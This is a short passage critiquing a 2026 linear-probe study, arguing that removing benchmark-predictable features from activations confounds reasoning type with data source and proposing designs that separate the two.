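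The comparison requires at least two sources with the same label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had no such sources in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, because each of their three kinds of reasoning came from a different benchmark. Their probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, after they removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the benchmark, the number of answer options and response length.

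Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only format. But each of the three kinds of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so this procedure would have reduced accuracy to about chance even if the model represented them perfectly. They acknowledge that it may have removed genuine signal and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. That would still leave differences in vocabulary and subject between the benchmarks. To separate reasoning from source, researchers would need several kinds of reasoning within one benchmark, or the same kind in several.
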